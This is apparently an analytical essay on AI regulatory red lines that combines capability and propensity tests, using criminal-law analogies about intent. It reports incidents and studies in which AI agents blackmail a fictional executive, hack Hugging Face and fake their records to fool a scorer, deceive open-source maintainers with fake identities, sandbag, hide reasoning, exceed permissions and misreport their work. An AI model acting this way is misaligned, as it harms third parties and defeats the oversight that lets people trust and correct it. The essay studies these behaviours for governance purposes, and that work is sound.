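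Even a validated score couldn't establish the harmful propensity that a combined red line requires, because it measures how much a system behaves as if it had purposes, without distinguishing good purposes from bad ones. Models working steadily towards a malaria vaccine or a pandemic could both score 4. The averaging is also questionable, because a system with four 4s and a 0 for temporal commitment would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest level even though it abandoned its goal at every interruption.

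### A defendant whose intent the jury may not consider

Courts sometimes can't examine a person's state of mind in the usual way. In *R v Goldsmith (Victoria)* (2024), a woman found with crack cocaine was unfit to stand trial, and the Court of Appeal had to decide whether "the act" that a jury considers under the *Criminal Procedure (Insanity) Act 1964* included her intention to supply it.

The Court of Appeal decided that it did not, and dismissed her appeal. It accepted that the intention to supply is the essence of the offence, but held that the "injurious act" is possession of the drug. It saw no difference in principle from murder, where an intention to kill or cause serious harm is also the essence of the offence, yet juries in these hearings have to ignore it. The court relied on *R v Antoine*, in which the House of Lords had thought it unrealistic and contradictory to investigate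 the intentions of someone who couldn't be tried because of their mental state.

This would be very unfair if the finding led to punishment, but it isn't a conviction. The judge can only discharge the defendant, order supervision or, with suitable medical evidence, send her to hospital, as happened here. If the jury isn't sure that she did the act, she is acquitted as she would be after an ordinary trial.

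The jury does sometimes have to consider purpose. *R v MB* (2012) concerned voyeurism, which requires watching someone's private act for sexual gratification. The court held that the watching and the purpose were inseparable, because the purpose makes the watching injurious. The prosecution must also disprove accident, mistake or self-defence if there is objective evidence of it. A suggestion by the defence that the defendant might have been mistaken is not enough.

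An AI model resembles a defendant who is unfit for trial in one respect. Testers can ask it what it was trying to do, but they can't treat its answer like evidence given under cross-examination. A regulator that followed *Goldsmith* would establish what the model did or could do, without considering intent, and would use the finding only to protect people, for example by restricting the model or ordering its developer to retrain it. This gives some support to a red line based on capability alone.

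The voyeurism case suggests that some red lines cannot be defined by conduct alone. Entering a network without permission is harmful whatever the reason, so a regulator can define it without mentioning purpose. Deceiving an operator is more like voyeurism, because a false statement might be an honest error. A red line against deception would therefore need some substitute for intent, such as evidence that the model's working contradicted its statement to the operator.

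The comparison with the defendant is also incomplete. She presumably either intended to supply the cocaine or didn't, and the law prevents the jury from trying to find out. It isn't clear that a model has an intention to find.

### A rate is not a commitment

Propensity can replace intent when the aim is only to prevent harm. Suppose a model carries out ten million tasks a month and, in one of every thousand, enters a hospital's computer system without permission. It will break in 10,000 times a month, and the hospitals will be no better off if neither a person nor the model intended it. A regulator could reasonably restrict the model without settling any question about its mind.

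But a rate leaves out what the model is trying to achieve. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman treats an intention as a commitment. Someone who intends to do something usually sticks to it, works out how to do it and looks for another way if the first fails.

A model that breaks into a network on purpose can be far more dangerous than one that does so by mistake, even if both do it equally often. Suppose two models each break into a hospital's live network in 3 tests out of 100. One mistakes the live network for the test network, while the other is trying to get patient records. When the hospital blocks the route they both used, the confused model stops breaking in, but the other writes to a nurse, pretends to be from the IT department and asks for her password.

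An average can also hide the circumstances in which a model breaks in. A 3% rate could come from a model that has a 3% chance of breaking in on each task, or from one that always breaks in on the 3% of tasks where nobody is keeping a log. At a hospital that never keeps logs, the second model would break in every time.

In principle, a complete account of a model's propensities would reveal all this. Ashton and Franklin describe a trained agent as following a fixed rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of several actions, for each situation. Testers who could see the whole rule would see the model switching from stolen passwords to the nurse, and would have little need to ask about its intentions. But they only ever see a small part of the rule, so knowing the model's intent would help them predict the rest. Intent is useful to a court for the same reason. Once jurors know that a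 man means to sell his cannabis, they can predict what he would do in situations nobody has observed, such as when his usual customer moves away.

A combined line should therefore require more than a rate. Testers can check whether a model stops when it is given what it seemed to be pursuing, and whether it finds another way when they block the obvious one. These tests would still measure propensities, but ones much closer to what criminal law means by intent. The results would be very weak evidence of the developer's intentions, though. Prosecutors who charged its directors with a crime of intent would still have to prove what those people meant to do.

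## How far an AI model's propensities can be shown

Researchers judge an AI model's propensities from how it behaves in tests, what it has done to real computer systems, and the reasoning it writes out as it works. No single fact about a model shows purpose as clearly as a dealer's scales and deal bags do, but the evidence is now good enough to show that some models break rules to finish a task. It is much worse at showing that a model wouldn't break them, which is what the developer of a capable model usually wants to prove.

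### A choice between two tools

The most direct test gives a model the means to do harm and records whether it uses them. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,874 tasks of this kind, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-proliferation, in which a model copies or modifies itself without permission. The dangerous tools are simulated, so even a model that couldn't design a pathogen can choose a tool described as able to design one. The test can therefore detect a harmful propensity before the model has the matching capability.

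Each task offers a safe tool and a harmful tool that would achieve the same result. In the instructions, the testers tell the model that the tools are equivalent in this way and warn it about the damage the harmful one would cause. When the model uses the safe tool correctly, it gets an error message attributing the failure to the system rather than the model. The testers then add pressure, such as a tighter deadline or a shortage of resources, and see whether the model switches to the harmful tool.

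Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% under pressure on the researchers' measure of how often a model picks the harmful tool. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score of the four models the researchers compared most closely. All four chose the harmful tool much less often without pressure. The scores were only weakly related to general capability, which supports treating capability and propensity as separate parts of a red line that requires both.

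The most worrying result came from renaming the harmful tools. When Sehwag and colleagues gave them harmless names, for example changing `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` to `enable_direct_log_access_mode`, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tools did the same thing and came with the same warnings. This is like a courier refusing a bag labelled "cocaine" but carrying one labelled "sugar" after being told exactly what is in it. A regulator who saw only the first score would have thought the model fairly safe.

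The 79.0% comes from a test in which the safe tool keeps failing, so Gemini has to choose between doing harm and leaving the job unfinished. A model with a working safe tool might never use the harmful one, so the figure doesn't predict how Gemini would behave in ordinary work.

### Blackmail in an imaginary company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers, mostly by giving them access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. The models blackmailed no one in control runs where they faced neither replacement nor a conflict with the company's goals.

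This is a conditional propensity, like a burglar's intention to shoot only if the householder corners him. The control runs are valuable because they identify the condition. They also show how far the scenario is from ordinary use, since the researchers supplied the threat and the secret and left the model few other ways to protect its position.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing the behaviour as the product of "deliberate strategic reasoning" and not of confusion. Anthropic also said it knew of no such case in real use. Models have since attacked real organisations, but in the incidents that investigators have examined most closely, they were trying to complete a task, not to avoid replacement. The blackmail study was right that models would do serious harm when something blocked their goals, but it is still weak evidence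 that they act to preserve themselves.

### Separating propensity from capability

If a model doesn't break into a database, it may lack either the propensity or the ability to do so. *PropensityBench* avoids this ambiguity by giving every model the same simulated abilities. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to resolve it with statistics.

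They start from a formula that psychologists use to score exams. If θ is a candidate's ability, b is the difficulty of a question and a is how sharply the chance of success changes with ability, then

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and more ability always raises that chance.

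With a propensity, it is possible to have too much. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is the best choice. An overcautious model will take the $10, and a reckless one will gamble on the $500. To choose well, a model's risk aversion has to fall within what the researchers call an "ideal band". If θ now stands for the propensity, and the band runs from l to u, the formula becomes

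P(success) = A σ(a(θ − l)) σ(a(u − θ))

The first σ becomes small when the propensity is too low, and the second when it is too high. The number A scales the curve so that a model in the middle of the band is certain to succeed. The researchers also increase the parameter *a* for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success at either limit close to 50%.

For the money question, the band runs from −3 (reckless) to 1 (slightly cautious). If a starts at 1 before that adjustment, a model with a risk aversion of −1 always chooses correctly. A model at 1 has about a 54% chance of doing so, and a model at 3 has a 4% chance. Researchers can estimate a model's θ from its answers to many such questions by finding the value that makes its pattern of successes and failures most likely. If u is infinite, no level of the propensity is too high, so the second σ equals 1 and the formula reduces to the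 exam formula.

The same idea would suit a propensity to attack computer systems. A company that wants to test its own defences needs a model that is willing to attack them, but not so willing that it also attacks systems nobody has authorised it to touch. A regulator who aimed only to minimise this willingness would rule out a useful model.

So far the evidence for the method is modest. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities, none of them harmful: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a tendency to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. They then tried to predict whether models would answer questions correctly, with and without information about propensities, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Adding propensities improved the score by an average of 0.019 on sets of questions that were new to the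 predictor, but brought no clear improvement on familiar sets. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long tasks where a model acts on its own, but they haven't tested that.

The researchers also found that instructions could usually raise or lower a propensity. For most combinations of model and trait, the correlation between the level they asked for and the level they measured was at least 0.9. A company that deploys a model writes its own instructions, so a measurement made without them may not describe the product customers use.

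### Two simulations that disagree

Two simulations of recent OpenAI models show how much their behaviour depends on the situation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

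In another simulation, described in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra extracted a login credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a script to get round a safeguard. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

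Asking which model has the worse propensity overall may be pointless, because Astra could be more inclined to attack when given a hard hacking task but better behaved in the workplace tasks that the second simulation seems to resemble. Anyone drafting a red line would have to specify which of these situations counts.

The 29.2% figure also mixes propensity with capability, because it counts only completed attacks. A less capable model that tried just as often would have scored lower. To compare the two models' propensities, a regulator would need to count all attempts, including failed ones.

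### What models have done to real systems

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation. On motive, METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It relied more on real incidents, the incentives that training creates, and the companies' own experiments. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside an artificial scenario in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

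METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its permissions and did something deceptive. The list proves that such behaviour happens, but it can't show how often, because it doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. The border agent's claim that most drug couriers know what they are carrying had the same problem.

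AISI set seven models a hacking challenge on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. It gave them access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs (about 8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

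| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the worst case, a Mythos agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI discovered this on 28 July, after its security monitoring detected traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

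This incident is better evidence of a harmful propensity than a simulation would be, because the agent did not just enter the wrong network by accident. It deceived real people over a long period and adapted when they resisted. AISI thinks the agent was only trying to solve the challenge, in which case it deceived the maintainer as a means to that end. AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that its targets were real, or whether it thought they were part of the exercise.

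The 21% figure is less reliable than it looks. One agent left public messages and account details on GitHub, and later agents found and used them, so the nine runs were not independent decisions to misbehave. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its permissions. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

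### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were taking an OpenAI test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to hack a target program through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data called a flag. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test.

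METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) points to a different main purpose. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were exchanging messages through a shared store of software packages. Many of them had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets can't be hacked through the specified flaw. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they already had the answers.

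The agents hesitated to use the flags because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 of them eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up that check, and METR believes the flags would have been accepted.

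Ward and colleagues infer an AI agent's intentions by guaranteeing the outcome it seems to be pursuing and seeing whether it carries on. Similarly, if police catch a student breaking into his school the night before an exam, they will assume he is after the exam paper, but if he already had a copy before he broke in, he must be there for something else. Here the agents created the same test conditions by accident. They carried on after they had the flags, so they can't have been after the flags alone.

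METR also used AI agents to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around its peak. Most of the 100 had several apparent motives.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
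| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100. For about 30, it was finding solutions or other agents' records, so OpenAI's first account was partly right. METR adds that the two motives are hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer.

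METR didn't check these classifications in detail. They were made by GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attackers. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that a disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR accepts that it might not have noticed if the model had lied, and no court would rely on an unchecked summary of the evidence by a participant in the offence. The finding about the scorer doesn't rest only on the classifications, though, since the agents' messages and projects also support it.

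The agents could not claim an honest mistake about their permissions, since one wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. At least one agent refused to join the attack. Another wanted to use an account it had found on a hacked server to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access, but it dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering. On this occasion the agents were more willing to hack a company than to manipulate a person, whereas the Mythos agent in AISI's test did both, a difference that a single "harmfulness" score would not show.

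Before its investigation at OpenAI, METR published a post on what outsiders should ask after an incident like this. Three of those questions fell outside the investigation's scope: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR therefore learned a good deal about the agents' intent that week but little about their propensities. Tests have the opposite weakness, because they can measure precisely how often a model behaves in a certain way without explaining its intent.

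*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action doesn't prove misalignment, and that when researchers have looked closely at worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. In 2025, some models seemed to resist being shut down, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda found in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models complied once their instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the task. In the Hugging Face case, a closer look changed the explanation without making it benign. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, which is less frightening than trying to seize power, but they still attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task, and many knew they shouldn't.

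### Reading a model's reasoning

METR could investigate motives because current models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they act. This reasoning is probably the closest equivalent to a dealer's list of customers, because the model writes it to do the task rather than to persuade an investigator.

A model's written reasoning is informative mainly because the model needs it. METR's progress report says the most capable models at the four companies can't work through long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies also said they hadn't deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable. If a developer rewarded a model for innocent-looking reasoning, the model might learn to write it whatever it was about to do. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought at all.

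In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' reasoning was in one respect more trustworthy than the record of their actions. The agents developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contain entries faked this way. The fakes METR found were small, obvious trials. The agents discussed the trick openly in their reasoning, which they showed no interest in disguising. They were trying to deceive the scorer and seem to have assumed that it wouldn't read the reasoning.

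A court would be wary of acquitting a man because his diary doesn't mention a crime, and there is similar reason to be wary of clearing a model because its written reasoning doesn't mention a harmful aim. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the right answer to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. A model can answer a short question without much written reasoning, so the result is weaker evidence about a hack that takes days. But it shows that incriminating reasoning is much stronger evidence of a harmful propensity than the absence of such reasoning is of a harmless one.

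Developers trust models' written reasoning enough to build monitoring systems around it. These systems have caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but they vary in quality and can be fooled.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Some patterns of activation accompany particular ideas, such as that a situation is fake. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that in some cases the model misbehaved more often when patterns linked to recognising tests were suppressed. An advantage of this kind of evidence is that it doesn't depend on what the model writes. However, somebody has to interpret each pattern, and there is no accepted way to identify a harmful intention from activations. For now, they are more useful for checking whether a test of a model was fair than for establishing its propensities.

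### When the model recognises the test

AI models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Schoen and colleagues examined an experimental OpenAI training run in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). During the run, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from about 2% to 20.6%. The model may have recognised more tests than its reasoning mentioned.

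Schoen and colleagues also found that models took fewer covert actions when made more aware of being tested, and more when made less aware. Anthropic's blackmail study suggests how large this effect might be. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. Part of that gap could have another cause, because the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

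A model that knows or suspects it is being tested may look safer or more dangerous than it is. It may behave better than usual if it expects someone to judge its honesty, and worse if it thinks its targets are imaginary. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that they were in a test, and attacked because of how they thought it would be scored. When Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests, their instructions had told them that they were in a simulation. A tester who knows only that a model suspected a test therefore can't tell which way to correct the result.

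METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes the way models adjust to being tested as "a significant challenge for propensity evaluations". It adds that capable models may also hold back in other kinds of test. If so, a red line based only on capability would have the same problem, because a dangerous model could stay under the threshold by doing badly on purpose. That would probably be harder to keep up than hiding a harmful propensity, though, since a tester can train or reward a model to do its best and see whether its score jumps. There is no equally simple way to make a model reveal its worst behaviour.

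### Did the test create the crime?

A tester who pressures a model enough may make it behave in ways it never otherwise would. Courts face a similar problem when undercover police persuade somebody to commit a crime. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents spent more than two years sending a man letters from invented organisations before he ordered an illegal magazine. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the prosecution hadn't proved that he was inclined to commit the crime before the government approached him. English courts look mainly at what the police did, and under *R v Looseley* (2001) they can stop a prosecution if officers did more than offer the defendant an unexceptional opportunity to break the law.

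These entrapment rules exist mostly for fairness, which matters little when nobody is going to punish the model. For a regulator, the practical problem with entrapment is that a test can create a tendency that ordinary use wouldn't bring out, which makes the result a poor guide to what will happen after release. The American approach, based on what the defendant was already inclined to do, is therefore the more useful of the two.

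AISI's test looks more like an opportunity than an inducement. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had internet access and no filters against hacking. He has a point about AISI's precautions. But most runs under similar conditions involved no such attack, and five of the seven models never made one. The set-up explains why the attacks were possible, but not why Mythos 5 made most of them. Some of the models that made no attacks may have been less capable, so the absence of attacks doesn't prove that they had better propensities.

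Impossible tasks are a stronger form of pressure, and both the AISI and Hugging Face incidents involved them. They are also common in ordinary life. An office worker might ask an agent to recover a file that no longer exists, or to finish a report using a database the agent isn't allowed to open. A propensity that appears only when a task is impossible is therefore still worth knowing about. So is one that appears only when a safe tool fails, as in *PropensityBench*, because real software often fails.

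The blackmail scenario is much closer to *Jacobson*. Few companies will have an agent that learns at the same time that an executive plans to replace it and that he has a secret worth exposing. The 96% figure measures how often the model resorts to blackmail in that situation, but the risk also depends on how often the situation arises. If it arose in one deployment in a million, even a model that always resorted to blackmail would do so very rarely. But if a hostile user could create the situation deliberately, its rarity in ordinary use would not be a reason to discount the risk.

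Testers can partly answer the entrapment objection by removing the pressure a step at a time, as Anthropic did in its control runs. If a slightly longer deadline stops the harmful behaviour, the pressure probably caused it. If the behaviour persists when the model has plenty of time, a working safe tool and clear permission to give up, it is much more like a settled purpose.

### What 300 clean runs prove

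Suppose that testers avoid all these problems. They run a model 300 times in realistic conditions, the runs are independent, the model never suspects a test, and it does nothing harmful. Its true rate of harm could still be about 1% per run. A model with a 1% rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing all 300 runs without doing harm, and the usual statistical standard rules out only rates that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. At a 1% rate, the model would commit about 1,000 harmful acts in 100,000 similar uses.

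| True rate of harmful acts | Chance that 300 runs are all clean | Expected harmful acts in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 10 |

Clean results rule out the worst models, since testers would almost certainly have caught one that did harm in 2% of runs. But they hardly distinguish a model that does harm once in a thousand uses from one that does so once in ten thousand. As a rough guide, n clean runs can show only that the rate of harm is below 3 divided by n. Testers would need about 300,000 clean runs to show that a model does harm less than once in 100,000 uses.

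Astra's 34 flags in 54,218 tasks show that a large test can find what a small one would probably miss. If each flag came from a different task, the rate was about one in 1,600, and a test of 300 such tasks would have had an 83% chance of finding nothing. Large simulations of this kind are feasible for routine work, where each task is short, but much harder for attacks that take days, such as the one on Hugging Face. METR estimates that it spent about $400,000 in computing credits just on analysing the records of that attack.

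The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and they often aren't. If testers invent ten situations and run each one 30 times, they have 300 runs but only ten situations. A model that always did harm in a quarter of all situations would have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. The agents in AISI's test weren't independent either, because some used what earlier ones had left behind.

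Evaluation awareness weakens the result further. If the model recognises 80% of the tests and behaves well whenever it does, only 60 of the 300 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Sixty clean runs are compatible with a rate of about 5%, or 5,000 harmful acts in 100,000 uses where the model doesn't suspect a test.

For a model that could help to start a pandemic, even one harmful act in 100,000 uses would be far too many, and no practical number of test runs without a harmful act could show that the rate was low enough. The developer would need other evidence that the model was safe, such as evidence that it lacked the capability or that safeguards would stop it.

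## How an AI red line could combine capability and propensity

Testers can rarely show that a model isn't inclined to do harm, so a red line that uses propensity as well as capability has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. Wrongly allowing the model could harm people, while wrongly stopping it would hurt the developer and everyone who would have used it well.

### What current rules say

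The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), requires developers to consider both capability and propensity. The Code is voluntary, but as its chairs explain in *AI Act Documents*, following it is one way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must consider a model's capabilities, its propensities and its affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has to affect the world. For example, a model might be able and inclined to hack a hospital but lack the affordance because it has no internet connection.

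The law firm BCLP lists some of the Code's examples, which include hacking and evading human oversight as capabilities, and misalignment, unreliability, "lawlessness" and discriminatory bias as propensities. Unreliability is closer to carelessness than to a harmful purpose, so propensity in the Code is broader than intent in criminal law. A developer has to repeat the assessment until every risk is acceptable. Propensity can affect that judgement, but a strong capability could make a model unacceptable even without evidence that the model is inclined to misuse it.

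OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, draws the line at capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches "Critical", the most serious level for hacking, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Propensity matters at the next step, because a Critical model's safeguards must cover both malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself.

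Google DeepMind approaches even misalignment partly through capability. It has committed to assess whether its models have the abilities needed to "undermine human control", according to a report for Apollo Research by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025). Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In its risk reports, Anthropic now argues, among other things, that its models have no dangerous goals.

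Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is the nearest framework to a combined line. It defines red lines as intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings that a model could contribute to one. Each threat scenario combines a deployment environment, a source of the threat and a capability that makes it possible. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses a red line must stop. None of the 18 models tested had crossed a red line, but the tests took place more than a year before Astra's release. Some of the tests also measure capability and propensity together. The biology test, for instance, covers both a model's knowledge of dangerous organisms and how often it refuses to share that knowledge, so a poor result could mean too much knowledge or too few refusals.

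Stix and her co-authors would rely less on capability and propensity because they think researchers understand too little about which ones lead to a loss of control. They would regulate where a company uses a model, what the model can access and what it has permission to do. These limits are a sensible precaution that any red line could include, but a company can quickly change a model's permissions, and a thief who copies the weights can ignore them.

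OpenAI has since suggested going further than its own framework. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, want developers to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. If they are right, evidence of a good propensity would never be enough to clear the most capable models. Their proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

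### What governments prohibit

Few governments have drawn a red line at either capability or propensity. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer, which excludes the United States and China. They found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. For example, a ban on using AI to break into hospital computers would target a use, a ban on models able to do so would target a capability, and a ban on causing a hospital to shut down would target an outcome.

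Use prohibitions are also more often legally binding: about half are, compared with a fifth of capability prohibitions. None of the 127 prohibitions sets a capability threshold for taking effect, and none covers offensive hacking capability, so a country that wanted a cyber red line would have no model to copy from this group. However, the counts exclude military and national security rules, and they depend on how legislators divide up their texts. Ten of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates.

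Schwab and colleagues have no separate category for propensity, but governments do ask for tests of it. New South Wales requires its agencies to follow an assessment framework that covers whether an AI system resists being shut down and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. Agencies must therefore check for propensity, but there is no stated level at which they must stop using the system.

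### Two releases in one month

Two decisions OpenAI made in September 2026 suggest how a company weighs the elements in practice. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in a coming model, GPT-6 Astra, and the company tightened its controls without waiting for proof. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later it released the model, at first to a limited set of organisations, and kept the most advanced hacking capabilities for a small group of testers.

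OpenAI relied partly on evidence about how Astra behaves. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test in which a model given a very hard hacking task could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for Sol.

Other evidence was less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without being detected. Transformer, an AI news publication, called the release irresponsible because Astra is unusually good at recognising tests and may have behaved well for that reason. In AISI's simulation, with the filters off, Astra attacked targets outside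 its task in 29.2% of runs.

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the new model was also less "lazy", meaning that it gave up less often when a task became hard. That may be connected with its faults, because a model that keeps trying has more occasions to exceed its permissions. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI kept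 the underlying model for further training. A developer could do much the same under a red line that combined capability and propensity.

The successor was presumably about as good at hacking as Astra, so the difference seems to be how the two models behaved. In effect, a dangerous capability led to safeguards and restricted access, while a worse propensity led to a halt. But Jain gave no figure for the bar, and the company that judged the model also stood to gain from its release. The bar may also have risen, because OpenAI had just paused training of its top models after an agent got round its internet restrictions. The second model might have passed a month earlier.

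### Four drafts of one red line

A regulator who wanted a cyber red line could do better by writing the rule in advance. The drafts below are illustrations that don't come from any existing law, and they share two definitions. A model has the specified capability if it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human guidance. It has the specified propensity if, in conditions the regulator has described, it uses that capability against systems it has no permission to enter, or helps users do so, more often than a set rate.

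| Draft | Wording | Legal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | No company may operate a model that has the specified capability. | Simple possession, as with cannabis or the smallpox virus |
| Both elements proved | No company may operate a model if the regulator proves that it has both the specified capability and the specified propensity. | Possession with intent, as in the new English knife offence |
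| Propensity presumed | The regulator will presume that a model with the specified capability also has the specified propensity. No company may operate it until the company shows otherwise. | Deemed supply, as in New South Wales |
| Graded duties | A company that operates a model with the specified capability must protect its weights, monitor its actions and restrict who can use it for hacking. If evidence also shows the specified propensity, the company must stop operating the model until it has retrained and retested it. | Simple possession of a drug, with a heavier penalty for intent to supply |

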